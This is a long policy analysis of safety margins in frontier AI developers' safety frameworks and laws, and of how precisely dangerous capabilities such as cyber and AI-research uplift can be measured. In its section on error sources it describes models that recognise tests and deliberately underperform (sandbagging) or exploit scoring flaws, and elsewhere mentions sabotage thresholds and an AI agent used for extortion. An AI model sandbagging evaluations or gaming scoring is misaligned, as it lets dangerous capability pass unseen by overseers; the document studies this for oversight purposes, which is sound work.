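AI developers mostly write their own limits, whereas bridge designers and reactor operators work to limits that a code or a regulator sets. AI developers also decide what a test has to show before a safeguard applies. A safety framework can therefore contain a margin without giving a number for it, for example in its schedule of tests or its rule for unclear results.

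### The buffer in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the algorithms. Tripling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms multiplies effective compute by nine.

The company had to repeat its tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It also had to design the tests with a sixfold buffer, so that a model just below the alarm level would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Such a model's effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be short of the threshold by a factor of about 1.5.

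Most of this buffer covered growth between tests. A more precise test would not reduce that growth, but a faster one would, because the company could run it more often. If Anthropic had tested its models at every doubling, a threefold buffer would have left the same factor of 1.5.

Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer after 13 months, in its revised policy of October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year, the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The revised policy instead required the company to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, and to estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling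 Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

Anthropic gave up its numerical margin because its tests were too inexact to support one. This complicates the premise that developers keep a margin because measurement is inexact. The company may have kept just as wide a margin afterwards, but outsiders could no longer check whether it was shrinking.

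### What the current frameworks require

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, while the new version makes most commitments to delay depend on what competitors do.

The July 2026 version has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for, and one concerns the automation of research. For each, Anthropic describes the protections it plans to have itself and a stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry, usually a "strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no cyber threshold.

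Anthropic no longer ties its tests to effective compute. It publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its policy has no fixed rule for unclear results, so the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. The wording of the sabotage threshold includes a margin, because the threshold applies as soon as it is "plausible" that the systems could do lasting damage through sabotage.

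OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two stages of testing. Before each major release, the company runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a danger threshold. An internal safety group then decides whether the model has reached the danger threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model, and starts preparing safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the danger threshold.

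OpenAI's framework does not specify how far below the danger threshold an indicative score should be, so the company could narrow that gap without amending the framework. The framework also does not require OpenAI to treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold, though OpenAI chose to do so with Astra.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold, meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If rapid progress makes the safety buffer inadequate, the company can test more often or change the alert threshold. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI has published the size of its buffer.

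Vague margins are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without specifying how to measure them. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and reflect companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do.

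In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would add a check during training, when a model may still be gaining ability from week to week.

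An early-warning level is useful even with a perfect test, because safeguards take time to build. For example, if models gain 2 points a month on a hypothetical scale where the danger threshold is 100, and safeguards take five months to prepare, work on them has to start when a model reaches 90. A developer that mistakes this 10-point gap for an allowance for measurement error, and shrinks it when the test improves, will reach the threshold before its safeguards are ready.

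Better measurement can also create new thresholds. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure with tests that closely track the potential harm. It keeps some others, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in a research category until methods improve. A good test for one of these would let OpenAI set a threshold for it, a safety gain that the margin formula does not capture.

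### Five kinds of trigger

Frameworks and laws use several quantities to decide when safeguards apply, and a more precise test of a model affects some of them much more than others.

| Trigger | Example | Effect of a more precise test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Safeguards start later if the developer must rule out the capability, and earlier if someone must prove it |
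| Expected harm | Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Small, unless estimates of attacks and damage improve too |
| Added risk | OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors | Small, because the limit depends on what others release |
| Rate of progress | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | A real acceleration shows up sooner |
| Training compute | The EU AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models | None |

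**Capability.** The wording of a threshold can matter more than the test. Until May 2026, Anthropic's upper weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own account, many models already met this threshold if it was taken literally. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19. The limit L is therefore higher for a model that gives a team substantial help but cannot replace such a specialist, even though the model's measured capability and the measurement error have not changed.

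An **added-risk** trigger depends on how much danger a model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve any risk report in which such a comparison plays a major part.

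The reasoning is sensible for one release, but the limit can rise over successive releases. Suppose each developer may release a model that scores up to 5 points above the best available model, which scores 80. The first release scores 85, a competitor's scores 90, and the fourth reaches 100 without anyone breaking the rule. A more precise test would probably make the limit rise faster, because each developer could use the full 5 points without fear of overshooting. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

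All three companies have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. OpenAI's critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's includes a doubling of the pace. Anterola and colleagues show that these can be equivalent. Doubling the pace for a year adds one extra year of progress, and so does a fivefold pace for three months, because the extra progress is 4 × 3/12 = 1 year.

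They propose a common threshold of five times the earlier trend for at least three months, using a company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks:

rate = (new score − old score) / time between the models

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 161, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rise of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.

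Measurement error matters more when the interval is short. If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.5 over 134 days and 1.0 over 61 days. But even perfectly precise scores would not provide an early warning, because the progress they measure happened before the new model was available to help with research. A company could also delay a release to make its pace look slower, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to see internal models.

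Anthropic revised its own version of the threshold in July 2026. The company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools contributed enormously but other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall pace constant.

**Training compute.** The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law applies to models above 10^26. Developers can count operations fairly exactly, and better tests of a model's abilities do not change the count or the limits, although the EU lets a developer argue that its model is an exception.

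Limits on training compute are poor guides to danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with the same number of operations will have nine times the effective compute after two years. Models below a fixed limit therefore become more dangerous over time.

### The burden of proof

A more precise test makes a rule stricter when the rule requires proof of danger, as with speeding tickets. The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose works this way. It uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. A model crosses the threshold if the lower end of the confidence interval for its rate of completing the whole attack is above zero.

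The result still depends on one lucky attempt, even though they chose the lower end of the interval to avoid this. A single success proves that success is possible, so the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One completed attack is therefore enough to trigger safeguards.

If a model crosses a danger threshold by completing an attack once, more testing makes it more likely that the developer will have to add safeguards. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 59.

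Now suppose the developer must instead show, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below 5 percent. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, so the developer needs 59 failures in a row. The safeguards apply until it reaches that number, so more testing can only lead to their removal.

Both calculations assume that the attempts resemble real use. Anterola and colleagues want to set in advance how much text a model may process in each attempt, because success rates rise steadily as this allowance grows. A model that fails every time under a small allowance may succeed under a larger one, which an attacker with more money can pay for.

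For biological weapons, the same researchers describe a threshold that works partly the other way. Experts would estimate how much a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success, and the threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the combined estimates was above 2. Suppose the estimates centre on 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 90th percentile is then 2.24, so safeguards apply. If better evidence cuts the standard deviation to 0.2, the figure falls to 1.86 and they do not, although the central estimate has not changed. (Anterola and colleagues also want statistically significant evidence of help at the hardest stages, which puts part of the burden back on showing danger.)

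Anthropic's 2024 policy clearly required the company to rule danger out. The current policy is less consistent, because its sabotage threshold applies when harm is plausible, but its threshold for automated research applies "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed, but still published the kind of report on sabotage risks that a crossing would have required. A developer that does this has less reason to settle a close case in its own favour, because it must do the same reporting either way.

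### The case for late triggers

The basic rule of Anthropic's first policy is what the company calls an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards are required. The company was trying to deal with dangers that did not yet exist. In 2023 its models could do little besides chat, and strict safeguards against threats such as automated hacking would have been a burden with no benefit. An if-then commitment postpones that burden until the danger is real. People who disagree about how soon that will happen can still agree on what to do when it does.

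This approach favours a trigger close to the danger and a good test to detect when a model reaches it. An early trigger catches many harmless models, and a company that repeatedly adds unnecessary safeguards may decide to loosen the policy. Anthropic says the commitments led it to build filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

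The "then" part, however, has to be ready before a model reaches the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI committed to halting further development of models with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework when Astra approached the threshold. Anthropic likewise left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later, and rewrote the policy before it had done so. With a precise test, either company would have known when it had reached the threshold, but it still would not have known what to do at that point.

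### The case for a limit on expected harm

Alternatively, a developer can first decide how much harm is acceptable and then work out which models and forms of release stay within that limit. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without such a figure still accepts some level of risk, but hides it in its choice of safeguards. If the developer publishes the figure, outsiders can judge it and notice if the developer later raises it.

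Anterola and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks, using the formula N × P × h. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this sum among ten kinds of attack, from password theft to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each kind they then calculated the harm from extra attacks by people using a model as capable as Mythos Preview:

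added harm = share of extra attempts × usual attempts × success rate × damage per success

For password theft, they assumed 20 percent more attempts on top of 80 million, a 12 percent success rate and $10,000 of damage per success. That gives $19.2 billion of additional damage a year. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 10 percent more attempts on top of 50,000, with $4 million of damage per success. They took the 60 percent success rate from the simulated network, where the model completed 6 of 10 attacks. That adds $12 billion.

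All ten kinds together come to $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model through a public interface. Multiplying by factors for other forms of release gives the following yearly totals:

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a copy of the model | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
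| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they borrow from California's law, where it refers to damage from a single incident. The total for public access is far above that figure, and the total for vetted access is below it. To get the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows.

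The paper calls most of its inputs "priors", meaning its own starting assumptions. These include the division among the ten kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and all the factors for release. The paper sets the ten amounts so that they add up to $500 billion. It also calculates the success rate for the corporate attacks a second way, by multiplying the chances at each stage, and gets 8.4 percent instead of 60 percent. It leaves this sevenfold difference as an open question. The paper makes no allowance for defenders who use AI. If defenders stopped three quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks, the central total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the limit.

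A better capability test would hardly change this calculation. Ten attempts on the simulated network leave the success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points, which changes the total by less than $5 billion, while uncertainty about the present cost of cybercrime changes it by a factor of ten. With the other inputs unchanged, the total would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack, because most of the harm comes from common crimes such as password theft. A $1 billion limit would therefore do little to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, and the developer's choice of who gets access would matter much more.

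For this reason, Anterola and colleagues do not base their cyber threshold on the dollar figures. They follow Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who in 2024 recommended using estimates of harm to help choose capability thresholds, which developers can then test for directly. This seems the best use of such estimates at present. The estimates show which assumptions matter most, so a developer that wants to narrow its margin can see that it needs better data on attackers and safeguards as well as on the model.

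### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal margin. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must then give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The Code requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin when they apply them. The margin must allow for changes in the danger, such as a model gaining abilities after the assessment; for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability; and for safeguards that people get round.

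The Code gives no number for the margin, but it lists reasons for having one, and a more precise test deals with only part of the second. A signatory that cut its whole margin in proportion to its measurement error would have trouble justifying the cut, because some of that margin covers risks that better measurement doesn't address.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures and requires a published framework. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

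California's law does not set a margin or a common threshold. As Anterola and colleagues note, it penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. A developer can narrow its margin by amending the framework. It must publish the new version with a justification, but no official has to approve the change.

### Rules that would keep a margin as tests improve

A framework could include **a fixed reserve**, the m in the margin formula, for failures that neither the tests nor the risk model cover. The main objection is that a company can easily drop a number it has no evidence for. The end of Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which was similar in form, illustrates this.

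Aircraft engineers have kept their safety factor of 1.5 without calculating it precisely, but they had a record of safe flights to support it. Even a well-chosen margin would not stop a company from redefining the threshold it measures the margin from.

A developer could also follow **a rule that splits the slack**, such as using half of any slack to build more capable models and leaving the other half unused. In the worked example with an unnoticed bias of 5 points, this would cut the chance of exceeding the limit from 13 percent to 3 percent. The developer wouldn't need to estimate unknown dangers and would still benefit from better tests.

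The objection is that the result depends heavily on how the rule defines slack. Suppose the test's standard deviation falls from 10 to 3, then to 1, then to 0.3. In the middle column below, the developer counts everything above the margin for measurement error as slack after each improvement, including what it saved earlier. In the last column, it counts only what the latest improvement freed.

| Standard deviation | Margin for measurement error | Margin kept, old savings counted again | Margin kept, only new slack counted |
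|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 8.4 |

After three improvements, the first method leaves a margin smaller than the bias, while the second always leaves a margin of at least about 8 points. A developer could also inflate its slack by exaggerating how bad the old test was. In a version that splits money or computing power, with half of the savings going to safety research, the developer can also count research it would have paid for anyway.

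Finally, a developer might need outside approval before it cuts a margin, as reactor operators do. The checks at Anthropic and OpenAI are internal. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. For a threshold shared by several companies, Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body has the power to demand audits and impose penalties.

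Reactor operators could expect to wait six to eight months for approval, and an AI developer may replace the model in question in that time. A regulator would also depend on developers for much of its evidence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission depended on the nuclear industry. If approval is slow or uncertain, developers have less reason to pay for better tests.

A regulator could save time by approving a test once and letting every developer that uses it claim the same reduction, as the Commission did with flow meters. But a flaw in an approved test can then affect many developers at once, as the flaw in the Crossflow meter affected six plants.

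## How precisely dangerous capabilities can be measured

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that some of its models had clearly come close to a danger threshold, but that it could not establish whether they had crossed it, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". The company had expected its thresholds to be much easier to apply, and it concluded that the science of evaluating models was not yet good enough to settle such cases. Anthropic had adopted its first thresholds more than two years earlier, so this casts some doubt on the premise that measurement is getting more precise.

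Failing a quick biology test is good evidence that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but passing one is only weak evidence that it can. Anthropic's biology tests therefore became much less useful once its models could pass most of them.

The slower laboratory trial that Anthropic supported came closer to measuring the danger itself, but its results were ambiguous and arrived after stronger models had come out. Such a delay biases the measurement. If a trial takes six months and models gain 2 points a month on the invented scale, even a perfect result describes a model 12 points below the current one. Recruiting more volunteers would reduce the scatter, but if that lengthened the trial, the result would be more out of date.

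### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how much AI models can do on their own is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure bears on two of the dangers in safety frameworks, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

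METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where t is the human time, p the model's chance of success, a its ability, and b the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50 percent. For an invented model with a horizon of 4 hours and b = 0.6, the chance of success is 77 percent on a one-hour task and 23 percent on a 16-hour task. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person.

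According to METR (2026), the true time horizon could in the past be about twice or half the estimate. METR (2026) also gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 below. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives those for Claude Opus 4.6. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
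| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6 |

The intervals are wide because METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to set an upper bound on its ability, and it had few of them. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If the hardest group had four tasks and a model completed three, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. With 75 successes on 100 tasks, the range would be 65 to 83 percent.

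METR's estimates had become sensitive to individual tasks. Its figure for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, but METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Relative to the size of the estimate, Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, but this does not make its estimate more reliable. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly sampling at random from its existing tasks. The interval shows how much the result depends on the choice among those tasks, but not how the model would do on longer ones. METR marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

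The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR nevertheless expanded its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating the times makes longer tasks affordable, but it can bias the results if the estimates are wrong in the same direction. In the full title of METR's update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

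METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on a strong result in one task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. Such evidence can show which model is better, but it is a poor measure of how far either is from a threshold.

### Where the errors come from

**Saturated tests** are too easy for the models being tested. They mainly add scatter to time-horizon estimates, but on ordinary benchmarks they also bias results downward, because a score cannot exceed the maximum. For example, Lee notes that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent. The leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, despite improving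 a great deal.

**Weak elicitation** also makes models look less capable than they are. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of writing a working attack program on each try. A tester who allows one try records 20 percent, but an attacker who can make ten tries and check each one has an 89 percent chance of getting a working one. METR tries to avoid this error by using a separate set of practice tasks to choose the model's tools and settings before the main test.

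Testers may also be working with an early version of the model. METR's figure for Mythos Preview comes from a pre-launch version. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some cyber tests. METR's figure may therefore be too low for the model that Anthropic launched.

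**Models that recognise tests** can bias a result in either direction. A model might do badly on purpose when it detects a dangerous-capability evaluation. If it can complete 60 percent of attacks but holds back in a third of the runs, testers will record 40 percent. After 1,000 runs, they will have an interval of 37 to 43 percent, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. A model can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which makes it look more capable than it is. METR searches for such cases with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs. Holding back is more dangerous than cheating when a developer has to rule out a capability, because it can make a model above the threshold look safe.

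**Training on similar problems** raises scores more than it raises general ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths, so solving one or two more could significantly lengthen a model's measured horizon. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity and machine learning problems, which developers train their models to solve anyway.

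**Errors in human completion times** affect every model's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get valid timings for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. It also reports that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

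ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, compared the effects of scatter and bias in these times. Allowing for random errors widened the intervals by only 14 percent. But if the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. There are plausible biases in both directions. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But METR also thinks its people probably took longer than experts who already knew the project, which would make the horizons too long.

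METR's estimates for the same model also change when METR revises its methods. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent (METR, 2026). A few weeks later, it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026).

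**The gap between tests and real use** usually makes models look more capable of ordinary work than they are. Test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on other people and unstated goals. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

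Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons predicted from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may exist because some real tasks were impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than any error that METR's intervals allow for.

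For dangerous uses, the bias could go the other way. An attacker can choose easy targets and step in when the model gets stuck. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. A test of whether a model can complete a difficult attack alone would be a poor measure of how much it could help such a person.

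Staff surveys probably overstate how much AI helps, because people may notice the hours a model saves more than the time they spend checking its work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12 times. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the company's overall pace of progress, since progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. Both numbers are very rough. If the staff exaggerate by a quarter, the true speedup is 9.6 times, which is too low for a doubling by Cotra's estimate. For a developer that must rule out a dangerous acceleration, an exaggerated figure at least errs on the side of caution.

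### What has improved

Composite indices deal with saturation by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a number for its capability, and each benchmark has one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise with capability. A statistical program finds the numbers that best fit the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test, provided other models' scores link the tests they were given.

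To see how this narrows an estimate, consider benchmarks with 100 questions each, on a scale where a model's odds of answering correctly rise by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of capability. The standard deviation of the capability estimate from one benchmark is

1 / √(100 × p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of questions the model gets right. At 98 percent, the standard deviation is 0.71 units. At 50 percent it is 0.20, because both the successes and the failures provide information. Combining four benchmarks on which the model scores about 50 percent reduces it to 0.10. Developers can keep adding harder benchmarks as models outgrow the old ones, without having to start a new scale each time.

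In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. The index also tracks METR's measure closely. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's version to predict a time horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, and the same method gave 40.3 hours for the launch version of Mythos Preview. Both figures were beyond the range METR considers reliable, so its tasks could not confirm them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their index shares most of its benchmarks' weaknesses, including that developers can train models to do well on them.

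Controlled uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people, remove some of the biases of staff surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up.

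Random assignment prevents the best researchers from all choosing the newest model, and a fixed task prevents people from using it only for the jobs that suit it. However, this pilot study covered only one task. It also compared two models with each other, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack, are easier to repeat than trials with people because they need computing power but no volunteers. On the 32-step network described earlier, a model completed 6 of 10 attacks, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. If it completed 60 of 100, that estimate would narrow to 50 to 70 percent. More runs would not show how the model does against a real company's security staff, though, unless the testers included such people in the exercise.

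Risk models can combine different kinds of evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds* recommends Bayesian networks, in which analysts link the factors that contribute to an attack and estimate how the probability of each depends on the others. They can use expert judgement where data are missing and update the estimates as evidence comes in.

Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model makes phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, much more effective. They run a trial that would give a positive result 80 percent of the time if this were true and 20 percent if it were not. A positive result raises the probability to 63 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 87 percent. If both trials used the same unrealistic messages, the second result would raise the probability much less. A Bayesian network can include this connection between the trials, but only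 if the analysts have noticed it.

### Where precision has risen and where it has fallen

Researchers can measure how fast models are improving much more precisely than how capable the newest one is. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves changed a lot. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. The main exception is an error that grows with task length. METR has fewer human timings for its longest tasks, so it could misjudge a recent acceleration.

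This should help most with thresholds for the pace of AI research, such as the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but even there the zone of ambiguity remains. In 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, but the second decimal place means very little when the interval is that wide.

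If 1.3 to 3 is a 95 percent interval, a developer that wanted to be 95 percent sure of being below 2 would need a central estimate of about 1.4. More data might not narrow the interval much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

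Measurement has therefore become more precise only in some respects. Testers can now measure more precisely how fast capabilities are improving, how models compare with one another, and how well models do on tasks that can be repeated cheaply and scored automatically. But estimates of how long a task the most capable models can complete have become less precise, and quick biology tests no longer give clear answers. These failures matter most for a safety margin, because a developer has to judge where its newest model stands relative to a threshold.

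A narrow interval can still miss the true value if the benchmarks share a bias. In the composite index example, combining 16 benchmarks on which a model scores about 50 percent gives an interval of ±0.1 units. If weak elicitation makes the model look 0.3 units less capable on all of them, the true value is well outside that interval. With only one benchmark, the interval would be ±0.4 units and would normally still include the true value. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The developer would need a different kind of evidence to find the error, such as a trial with better elicitation or data on what people do with the model after release.

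## What AI developers have done when their measurements were clear or unclear

If more precise measurement raises risk in the way the five premises describe, developers would be cautious while a test result is unclear, then build more capable models or release them faster once it is clear. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have only sometimes followed this pattern, and nearly every case has at least one other plausible explanation.

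### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the company's stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and released the model with only the baseline safeguards. It warned that a model in the near future might need ASL-3. Anthropic could no longer tell whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

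Anthropic says it uses separate AI programs to check conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of weapons-related content, which takes a "moderate" amount of computing power. It also says it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and security staff might notice.

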